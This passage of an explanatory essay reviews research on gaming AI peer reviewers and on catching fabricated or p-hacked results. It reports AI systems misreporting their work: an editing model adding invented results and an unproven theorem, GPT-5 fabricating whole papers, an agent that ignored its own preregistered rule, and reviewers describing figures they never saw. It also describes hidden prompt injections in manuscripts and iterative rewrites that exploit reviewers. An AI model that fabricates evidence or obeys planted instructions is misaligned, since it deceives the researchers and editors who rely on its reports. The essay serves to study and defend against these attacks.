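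The procedure did not prevent changes to the science. The instructions asked for missing comparisons and deeper analysis, which are hard to supply honestly without new experiments. The researchers checked the content only afterwards, by counting changed words in all 60 papers and reading five whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented results and another a new theorem without a proof. Fabrication therefore accounts for some unknown part of the 0.45-point increase.

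Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, ran a more careful test on 984 papers from the reviewing system that serves ACL. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited each paper ten times. When it rescored the unedited papers, 27% scored higher and 28% scored lower by chance alone. When the prompt allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% scored higher and 22% scored lower. A version of Baumann and colleagues' prompt without the parts that invited new content had no effect that met the study's strict significance threshold. Invented content may therefore explain part of the original gain, although the two teams also used different models.

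Cosmetic editing seems to have a small effect, but repeated revision guided by reviewer comments can raise scores more. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) locked each paper's data, figures, equations and proofs, and let an agent revise the rest for up to eight rounds using the AI reviewer's comments. Scores rose by 1.21 points on average across three reviewing models, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Changing how the paper presented its place in the literature, or expanding the discussion, raised scores much more than tidying sentences. Emphasising strengths worked better than answering criticisms, which often backfired.

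### Rewriting only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. In each round, a model wrote four new abstracts and an AI reviewer assessed the paper six times with each one. The best abstract became the starting point for the next round. Five rounds took about 120 reviews, five minutes and $1.

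The team rewrote the abstracts of 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR and half from Agents4Science, in three ways: a paraphrase with the same meaning, a new abstract based on a summary of the paper, and one that exaggerated the contribution. Counting only the highest-scoring version of each paper, about 38% of papers scored significantly higher than with their original abstract. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

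These gains leave out the papers for which the method failed, so the average over all papers must be lower. Each paper also had three chances to pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate, so luck alone could produce successes on up to 15% of papers. The observed 38% is well above that.

The method worked on more than half of the papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Paraphrases and new abstracts worked more often on human-written papers than on AI-written ones, perhaps because AI-written papers already suited the reviewer.

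The team also tried new abstracts on 20 medical papers from the journal Nature Communications. With Gemini, four papers gained significantly, by 0.66 points on average. With GPT-5.4 Mini, only one did. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the abstract matters less in these longer papers, where it makes up about 1.5% of the text. That is plausible, but the journal papers also came from a different field, had already passed peer review, and faced different review criteria. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also provides little evidence about other fields, because only 12 of its 100 papers came from outside AI and medicine.

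In these tests, the author could test rewrites on the same model that later gave the score. The researchers therefore also scored the finished abstracts with models and review prompts that the search had not used. Fewer papers' scores rose, but those that did rose by about as much as before, so an author can benefit without knowing which model a conference uses.

### Which changes matter, and to which reviewers

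Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested newer models on 120 ICLR 2026 submissions. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite one aspect of each paper at a time, in opposite directions. Emphasizing the reported results more raised the average score by 0.29 points, and emphasizing them less lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19 and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35, so the same contribution scored about half a point less when described cautiously than when described boldly. Simpler or more sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference.

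The team then made all the favourable changes at once. This table shows the average change in score:

| AI reviewer | GPT-5.5 rewrite, standard review | GPT-5.5 rewrite, strict review | Opus 4.8 rewrite, standard review | Opus 4.8 rewrite, strict review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.23 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.46 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.28 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
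| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.19 |

Opus's rewrites raised scores from every reviewer, while GPT-5.5's did little to raise scores and lowered Sonnet's. Under the strict prompt, reviewers were told to support high ratings with concrete evidence and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points across the single-aspect rewrites but did not make the reviewers less sensitive to rewriting.

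Low review scores tended to rise after almost any rewrite, and high ones tended to fall. Part of this is regression to the mean, because extreme scores are often partly luck. Rewriting is therefore more likely to help an author whose paper has just scored badly than one whose paper has scored well.

### AI reviewers agree too much

A rewrite that raises one AI reviewer's score often raises others' scores too, because AI reviewers judge papers similarly. In the 60-paper experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the scores of two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers also raised the same points in the same words. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in real ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

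The experiment used only two models and one review prompt, which makes agreement more likely. The team also analysed all 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 papers, using Pangram's labels to identify the AI-generated ones. Those reviews were only slightly more alike than the others.

Two excellent reviewers would also agree, so agreement isn't a fault in itself. To compare how informative human and AI scores were, Baumann and colleagues used each to predict ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. The average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score.

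This comparison is biased in favour of people. Many papers had fewer AI reviews than human ones, and an average of fewer scores is noisier. Among papers with at least two of each, the gap shrank to 80% for people against 75% for AI. The area chairs also saw the scores before deciding and may have trusted the human reviews more. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence that people judge research better. Agreement among the AI reviewers still matters for gaming, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a preference they all share.

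### Would the same changes sway people?

None of these experiments gave human reviewers the original and rewritten versions of a paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that experts would judge both versions about equally. But people respond to style, as the lower ratings for non-native English show, and a bold claim of novelty probably impresses some of them too.

Hatzel and colleagues want a study in which people review both the original and edited versions of a paper, but consider it practically impossible to have a paper reviewed again after editing. That may be true within a conference, but elsewhere researchers could recruit specialists and randomly give each one a single version. If the human scores rose as much as the AI scores, peer review in general would be vulnerable to laundering. Even then, AI reviewers would be easier to exploit, because an author can test each draft on them.

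### Hidden instructions

A cruder way to influence an AI reviewer is to hide instructions for it in the manuscript, for example in white text. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were doing this. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, and Jacobs, in *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*, reports that the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another said the hidden instructions tested whether reviewers were breaking the rules by using AI. *Hidden Prompts* rejects this defense because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A real test could have asked the AI to include a harmless telltale phrase instead of praise.

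According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR and CVPR responded by treating hidden instructions as collusion, and ICML can reject an offender's other submissions as well. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that NeurIPS, like ICML, hid instructions of its own in submissions to catch AI-written reviews, and that some reviewers objected. One of them, the AI researcher Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and called it a "poor mechanism".

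Models in use in 2026 still follow such instructions at least some of the time, as ICML's trap showed. They may be less likely to follow a request for a high score than a request to include a harmless phrase. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that when researchers added manipulative text to 50 rejected papers, the average scores from some AI review systems changed only slightly. This may be because a second model, which combined the reviews, never received the added text. But the system with the smallest average change also had a standard deviation of about two points, so some individual scores moved a lot.

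Conferences can ban hidden instructions and search files for them. Laundering leaves only ordinary sentences, so there is nothing similar to search for.

### Defences against laundering

Using several different models as reviewers should help a little. In the table above, Opus's rewrites gained 0.47 points with GPT-5 mini, 0.09 with GPT-5.5 and 0.19 with Claude Sonnet 5 under the standard prompt. The average score across all three would have risen by 0.25, about half the gain with GPT-5 mini alone. An author could optimise a paper against the whole panel. Li, Zhang and colleagues expect that this would make rewrites work better on models outside the panel, but they didn't test it.

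Their transfer tests do show that if a conference kept its reviewing model secret, authors would succeed less often, though many still would. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to look for biases, so Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their models and prompts. A conference could publish a list of models and choose from it at random for each paper, although nobody appears to have tested this either.

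Another idea is to convert every paper to a standard form before scoring it. Researchers have tested this only for layout. Li, Zhang and colleagues converted all their papers to the same plain text format, and the new abstracts still raised scores. Having a model rewrite all the prose in a neutral style might work better, but it could introduce errors or keep the author's emphasis. An easy first test would be to take papers that researchers have already rewritten to raise their scores, put the original and rewritten versions into the neutral style, and see whether the difference in scores disappears.

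A conference could also have the AI reviewer judge a list of the paper's claims and the evidence for each, instead of its full text. *AI Review Is a Systemic Risk to Peer Review* proposes splitting each AI review into separate points that cite evidence and that authors can dispute. Both approaches leave less room for persuasive framing, but no published work has tested either against papers rewritten to raise their scores. A list of claims would still repeat any exaggerations or invented results in the paper.

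Before a conference uses an AI reviewer's scores in its decisions, it should test the reviewer on old papers and on copies rewritten only to raise their scores. Otherwise the organisers won't know how many points an author can gain by rewriting alone.

### Doesn't clearer writing deserve credit?

Clear writing deserves a higher score, and review forms have a presentation score for it. But in the experiment with rewritten abstracts, the soundness and contribution scores rose more than the presentation score. A new abstract can help a reviewer understand why a result matters, so some increase in the contribution score may be fair, but it can't make the experiments sounder. The new abstracts also weren't more fluent by the researchers' measure, and Yang and colleagues found that ordinary polishing didn't explain their gains.

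Authors who write in a second language have an especially good reason to use a language model, because it can remove a disadvantage unrelated to their research. A ban on AI rewriting would hurt them and would be almost impossible to enforce. If everyone uses AI to rewrite their papers for higher scores, the advantage largely cancels out, but the papers become more alike and cautious authors have to exaggerate to keep up. A better rule would let authors polish their text freely, hold them responsible for every claim in it, and give area chairs the AI reviewer's comments without its score.

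## How often reviewers catch fabricated results and errors

A language model that can rewrite a paper can also invent its experiments. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would notice by having GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. The model made up data, then produced figures, tables and text to match.

Each paper used one of five manipulations, or all of them together: claiming very large improvements, comparing the new method only with methods that made it look good, making a show of statistical rigour, using a highly polished presentation, and including a proof with a hidden gap.

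Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed every paper, and the researchers averaged their scores. They set two pass marks by first running the same panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. At the stricter mark, 7, the panel accepted about 32% of the real papers, roughly the same share as the conference did. At the looser mark, 6.67, real papers that passed had about an even chance of having been accepted by ICLR.

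| Manipulation | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, looser mark | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large claimed improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Show of statistical rigour | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
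| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

In five of the six groups, the invented papers did better than the average real submission. The most boastful papers did best. No human reviewed the invented papers, so these figures don't show how they would have done at a real conference.

The reviewers often gave accepting scores to papers they had flagged. Depending on the manipulation, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the papers and gave an accepting score to 26% to 52% of those it flagged. For three of the six groups, o4-mini accepted every paper it flagged, but these figures rest on only a handful of papers. Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

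They also tried adding an integrity check, which required the reviewer to say whether the paper's content was supported or at risk of being fabricated, and to quote evidence. On a new set of 50 invented and 50 real papers, the share that drew at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The acceptance rates appear to cover both invented and real papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers that deserved it. Still, raising more concerns clearly didn't lead the reviewers to accept fewer papers.

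In *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), by contrast, a structured search for errors made AI reviews stricter and better at telling papers apart. One possible reason is that a specific error, unlike a general suspicion of fraud, gives the reviewer something to mark down.

The reviewers in *BadScientist* were 2025 models that read each paper once, without tools. They also came from the same company as the model that wrote the papers, so they may have shared its preferences. Newer models would probably do better, but any reader is limited because an invented number looks the same on the page as a measured one.

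### Most flags would be wrong

In the integrity check, o3 caught 81.6% of the invented papers and wrongly flagged 44.9% of the real ones. The other two models caught none.

Half of the papers in that test were fabricated, which is presumably far more than at a real conference. Suppose that a conference receives 1,000 submissions and 50 of them, or 5%, are fabricated:

fabricated papers caught = 0.816 × 50 ≈ 41

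real papers wrongly flagged = 0.449 × 950 ≈ 427

share of flags that are right = 41 ÷ (41 + 427) ≈ 9%

More than 90% of the flagged authors would be innocent. If 20% of submissions were fabricated, 31% of the flags would be correct. A conference therefore needs some idea of how common fabrication is to interpret a flag.

The detector mainly needs to raise fewer false alarms, and catching more fabricated papers wouldn't help much. When the researchers asked o3 only to look for fabrication, not to review the papers, it caught 98% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 84% of the real ones. At the same conference, about 6% of the papers it flagged would be fabricated, barely more than the 5% expected from picking papers at random. For half its flags to be correct, a detector that caught 41 fabricated papers could wrongly flag only 41 of the 950 real ones, or about 4%.

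A clean result is more informative, because only about nine of the 532 unflagged papers (1.7%) would be fabricated. A conference could therefore use the detector to choose which papers to examine closely, but it would have to examine almost half of them. Jiang and colleagues warn that false alarms may fall more heavily on people whose writing is unusual, including those who write in a second language.

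### Errors planted in real papers

Reviewers can catch an ordinary error more easily than a careful fabrication because the paper itself contains evidence of the error. Researchers usually measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some in sound papers and checking whether the reviews mention them.

Human reviewers do rather badly at finding planted errors. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the reviewers commented on an average of two. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a similar study with 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 per paper.

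Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find about 66%. The real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes.

The best AI reviewers find more than this. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several models and two commercial review tools on them. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3, one of the commercial tools, found the fewest, 30. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. Their best system caught 71.6% of the errors, using GPT-5.5 to read the paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. Without this procedure, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8%.

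The share of errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. When they asked only for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. An editor therefore learns very little from a report that lists no errors if the AI reviewer is unnamed.

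Different models also miss different errors. Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and Nguyen and colleagues' six models found 83.3%. Running the same model several times didn't help in Litvak's test, so a conference would do better to use several models than repeated reviews by one.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the human ones because the papers and errors were different, and a person writing a review leaves out minor points that a model would list. More comments give a reviewer more chances to hit a planted error. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak didn't check how many were correct.

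Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false alarms, by having the same systems review unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false, although an AI panel made most of these judgements and could have made the same mistakes as the reviewers. Mathematical objections were much less reliable, with 30% judged false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers. The system that Nguyen and colleagues tested has a public version, whose users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. They complained mostly about false positives and trivial points.

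Accurate comments can still lead to a useless verdict. One model in Hamroun's test recommended major revision or rejection for every article, so its verdicts did not separate flawed articles from sound ones. AI reviewers can also fail to react to flaws. When Dycke and Gurevych (2026) broke the link between papers' results and conclusions, the AI-written reviews did not change significantly.

Some AI reviews don't depend on the evidence the model was given. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers described figures they hadn't been given. When they did have the figures, they scored papers slightly higher and caught fewer errors.

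All seven errors that no system in Litvak's study found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan fixed before seeing the data). A careful reviewer would have asked whether the authors had tried other measures, but none of the systems did. These misses are especially relevant to gaming because the problem with p-hacked reports that pass review is also an omission, since they leave out other analyses that were run.

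### AI reviews against paid experts

Other studies measure which reviews people find more useful, and AI does very well in them. King and Worthington used 124 draft papers that university researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before they go to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers with the same instructions.

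*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 compared AI and human reviews in pairs and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones and cited no invented sources.

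The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to the choice of judges. Li argues that AI models reason similarly, so GPT-5.5 may have favoured Claude's reviews because it would have made the same points. The human editors hadn't read the papers as closely as the authors or a dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't properly assess a review's scientific depth.

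King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection. They chose a judge model from a different company and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. This mostly rules out a preference for AI prose, but the two models could still have similar standards for what to criticise. The second objection is harder to answer. An editor can easily see that a review is clear and thorough, but needs to know the paper to tell whether the review's main criticism is right.

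Authors know their own papers best, but they also have an interest in lenient reviews. Li cites a study in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. The largest survey, from AAAI's pilot, favored AI reviews instead. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, in which the system produced nearly 23,000 reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper, and gave no scores or recommendations.

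Authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 responses. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and answering was voluntary, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

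The reviewers and committee members saw the AI as an addition to their own work. Of them, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

This is strong evidence that authors should get an AI review before they submit. Li's broader complaint is that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal journal process. Authors there must answer every comment, so they would welcome a long list much less than they do when they can ignore most of it.

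### Why a helpful reviewer can be easy to deceive

Neither study tested whether AI reviewers resist deception. The researchers who sent drafts to rapidPeer wanted to find their own mistakes, and the service told its reviewers to be constructive and not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal.

Suppose a reviewer says that a paper needs error bars and a comparison with one more method. This is good advice, and an honest author will improve the paper by running the extra experiments. But a dishonest author can make up the results, in which case the same advice makes a fraudulent paper more convincing.

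A helpful reviewer takes the paper's account of the experiments as true and asks how to improve the study, but catching deception requires doubting that account, and most of the time the doubt will be wasted effort. Doing well on average is also enough for a helpful reviewer, whereas a dishonest author can look for the one kind of flaw that a reviewer always misses.

Authors can fake the features that make AI verdicts informative about honest papers. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a model's verdict on finance and accounting papers predicted whether they would be published, mainly through its judgements of how convincing the analysis was and how clear the writing was. The invented papers in *BadScientist* were designed to look convincing and clear.

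A model can also see a flaw and still prefer the flawed design. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) showed models pairs of experiment designs, one from a published paper and one with a flaw added, and asked which was sounder. The best models chose correctly about 78% to 79% of the time. A pair counted only if the model got it right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. About 14% of the pairs may not have had a valid answer, and the researchers had removed the easiest ones, so the models' true ability is probably higher. When the models chose wrongly, they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked specific, transparent or conventional. One model preferred a design that leaked information to the method being tested, because the proposal disclosed the leak.

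King and Worthington suggest that a journal could publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with the paper, along with a letter about any remaining disagreements. Honest authors would fix many errors before an editor saw them, but dishonest authors could use the same prompt to keep revising until the AI reviewer had no objections. According to Turner, the proposal also includes a second AI review with a private prompt, which would make this harder, but that reviewer would still have only the author's account of the work.

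### Reviewers that can run code or search the literature

Tools let a reviewer check some claims instead of judging how plausible they sound. Zubeldia and colleagues compared reviewers with and without tools. One reviewer with tools was Claude Code, a coding agent that could run programs and download papers. It used Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as one of the reviewers without tools. The team's own system, Skepthical, goes further by requiring separate agents to test equations with algebra software, recalculate numbers and read the cited papers. All four reviewers in the table had long, detailed instructions.

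| Reviewer | All errors, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | Numerical errors, astrophysics | Mathematical errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 72.2% | 53.3% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 81.1% | 61.3% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Code | 73.3% | 61.0% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 26.7% |
| Skepthical | 76.7% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 46.7% |

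On astrophysics papers, tools helped Claude catch exactly the errors that a short program can check. They made almost no difference on machine-learning papers, which had fewer equations and numbers to test. GPT-5.5 without tools did at least as well overall as Claude Code, so a good model can make up for a lack of tools on this kind of error.

Claude Code did not make full use of its tools. When the team gave it only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no code and caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, fewer than the same model caught without tools. Even with the long instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical was required to read cited papers, which probably explains its large lead on citation errors in astrophysics. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to remember enough of the literature to spot many false citations. Skepthical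 also combines models from three companies, so its results can't be attributed to its tools alone.

The AAAI system could run Python and search the web. It caught 63.9% of 783 errors planted in earlier AAAI papers, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The system also worked in several stages and criticised its own draft, but the test didn't measure the effect of these steps separately from that of the tools.

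Rerunning a study's code is a stronger check, but a paper can pass it and still be misleading. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five AI-written drafts and reproduced the reported numbers each time, so its main criticisms were about interpretation. One draft's abstract presented an improvement from adding some data, although random data had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule in advance for when such a result should count but didn't apply it. The reviewer could catch this because it had the control experiments and the rule as well as the paper. Similarly, the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did better when it had logs and code.

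Reviewers get the best results when they can experiment. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) had a language model examine programs that predict patients' outcomes. The model could enter any patient details and see the prediction, but it couldn't see inside the programs. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, covering 23 of 24 flawed programs. An ordinary audit script found all 24, as its design almost guaranteed. Because the reviewer chose the test cases, the developer could not steer it towards cases the program handled well.

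Jiang and colleagues did not test reviewers that can use tools and left that to future work, so nobody knows how well such reviewers would detect their invented papers. Requiring authors to submit working code would have stopped all of these papers, because there were no experiments to run. A more careful forger could submit a program that generates the invented data, and rerunning it would reproduce every number in the paper. To catch this, the reviewer would have to read the code or run the method on data the author didn't supply.

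## Fixing the analysis in advance, or correcting for the search afterwards

Reviewers usually can't tell whether an analysis was planned or chosen after a long search. To address this, researchers can either commit to an analysis before they see the data, or let the agent search and then estimate how much the search affected the result.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means fixing the hypothesis and analysis in a dated record before seeing the data. Researchers usually file this record with a public registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF). The record states which outcome they will measure, whom they will exclude, how many people they will study and which statistical test they will run.

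In the earlier job-training example, a researcher who registers a single test on women over 50 cuts the chance of a false positive from 64% to 5%. The researcher can still look at the other 19 groups, but readers will know that those results are exploratory.

With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before any results exist. The editor can't later reject the paper for a null result, so the author has little reason to search for a significant one.

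The best-known evidence is a 2021 psychology study by Anne Scheel and colleagues, who looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The choice of topic may explain part of the gap, since more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may prefer this format for ideas they doubt. But even among those that tested something new, only half had positive results.

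A similar change happened in medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

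### Running the study first and registering later

A registry's timestamp shows when the author deposited the plan, but not when the author first saw the data. In a clinical trial this matters little, because recruiting patients takes years and leaves records. With a public dataset, an agent can try 100 specifications in about 15 minutes, register the best one, and report it a week later as if it had not been run before. The paper will match its plan and may look more trustworthy than an honest paper. Registered reports have the same weakness when they use existing data.

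An author can also register many plans and mention only the one that worked. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. These rules help against human authors, but a language model can easily reword a plan so that it doesn't look like a duplicate.

The best solution is to use data that nobody has yet. An author who studies NHANES, for example, could register an analysis for the next survey. If the data already exist, the organisation that holds them could withhold them until the researcher has deposited a plan. Someone must then compare the paper with the plan, because agents don't always follow their own rules.

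### Preregistering for the next language model

Many studies now use a language model to produce their data, for example by labeling thousands of texts. Ordinary preregistration doesn't stop researchers from adjusting the prompt or settings until the labels fit the hypothesis, because they can try the model before writing the plan.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet:

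1. The researcher develops the prompt and settings on current models.
2. The researcher registers them, together with the statistical test and a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. When a company releases the first eligible model, the researcher runs the study on it and reports the result.

They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were AI-written. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day was lower about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

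On the reviews, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, and on the diaries 32 of 44 (73%) failed. The team also followed its own advice and registered the experiment in March 2026. Grok 4.20 was the first eligible model to appear, and six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on it.

About 24% of all valid diary results crossed the 53% line, so if a hack on one model had no bearing on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail on the next model. The actual failure rate is close to that, so searching for a good prompt gave the researcher almost no advantage. On the reviews, only 12% of all valid results crossed the line, but 26% of the hacks carried over, so some prompts did push successive models in the same direction.

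The 53% threshold is also very low. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 184 valid diary results reached that. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a strong hack would survive.

Even when Thomas and colleagues assumed that the researcher would register the most promising combination, at least 60% of hacks failed under the protocol. The protocol also detected real differences about as often as a second run on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which is short enough for most studies.

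However, the protocol works only when a model produces the data. If an agent has p-hacked an ordinary survey, rerunning its code after a new model comes out will give the same result.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues accept that someone may already have searched through possible analyses, and they measure how unusual the reported result is. Their m-value (short for "multiverse value") is the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data, picked at random, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value instead concerns hypothetical new data analyzed in the same way.

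To estimate it, they use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. For the question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, it worked like this:

1. A language model wrote short descriptions of researchers who were for immigration, against it or neutral.
2. Twenty agents with each description tried 100 specifications apiece and logged all of them, about 6,000 in total.
3. A separate AI reviewer removed the analyses with major errors, which left 4,392.
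4. The team sorted these by result and found where a reported claim fell among them.

The m-value is then

m = 2 × share of analyses at least as far out on the same side

For example, GPT-6-Luna's finding that immigration lowers support for unemployment benefits had a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −2.63. Gunsilius and colleagues compared it with 811 analyses by other agents. About 12% had a z-score at least that low, which gives an m-value of about 0.23, so the finding was fairly typical.

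Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human research teams. If these analyses were random draws from the agents' collection, 5% would fall in its most extreme 5%, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' fell there, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

Selective reporting would explain this, but so would too narrow a collection of agent analyses. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that none of the agents tried, and some of these could look extreme even if nobody selected them for their results. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so a few unusual teams could have a large effect.

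The collection is useful even without an m-value. The middle 95% of its z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of the same data could find a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured in effect size, the range was almost three times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Building the collection cost about $100.

### Who decides what is defensible?

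The m-value depends on the choice of agents, their beliefs, their prompts and the reviewer that screens their work. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an "extremely anti-immigration" persona could fill the collection with negative results, making a claim that used to look extreme look ordinary. An author who calculates an m-value for their own paper could do this on purpose.

When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with a different agent and model, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but it doesn't settle which beliefs to include. Newer models also seem to ignore the personas, so they may explore a narrower range of analyses and make an honest but unusual one look suspicious.

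An extreme result can also be correct. If most analysts overlook an important difference between countries, the one who accounts for it will get a low m-value. A false claim will look typical if most analyses share the same flaw. I would therefore treat a low m-value as a reason to question the author's choices, not to reject the paper. The journal should choose the agents and prompts before it sees the claim.

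### The replay correction

Gunsilius and colleagues instead keep the prompt fixed and change the data to find out whether the agent is more likely to report an analysis because it gave a good result.

Suppose there is no real effect and the test is sound. The probability of a p-value of u or lower is then simply u. But readers see the p-value only if the agent selects that analysis, so they need the probability among the selected cases. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, says that

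P(p ≤ u, given selection) = u × P(selection, given p ≤ u) ÷ P(selection)

The last two terms form the selection multiplier, λ:

λ = how often the agent selects the analysis when its p-value is u or lower ÷ how often it selects it overall

Setting u to the p-value that the agent reported gives

corrected p = λ × reported p

If the agent would choose the same analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If it chooses the analysis only when the result is at least this good, λ is 1 ÷ p and the corrected p-value is 1, so the result is no evidence.

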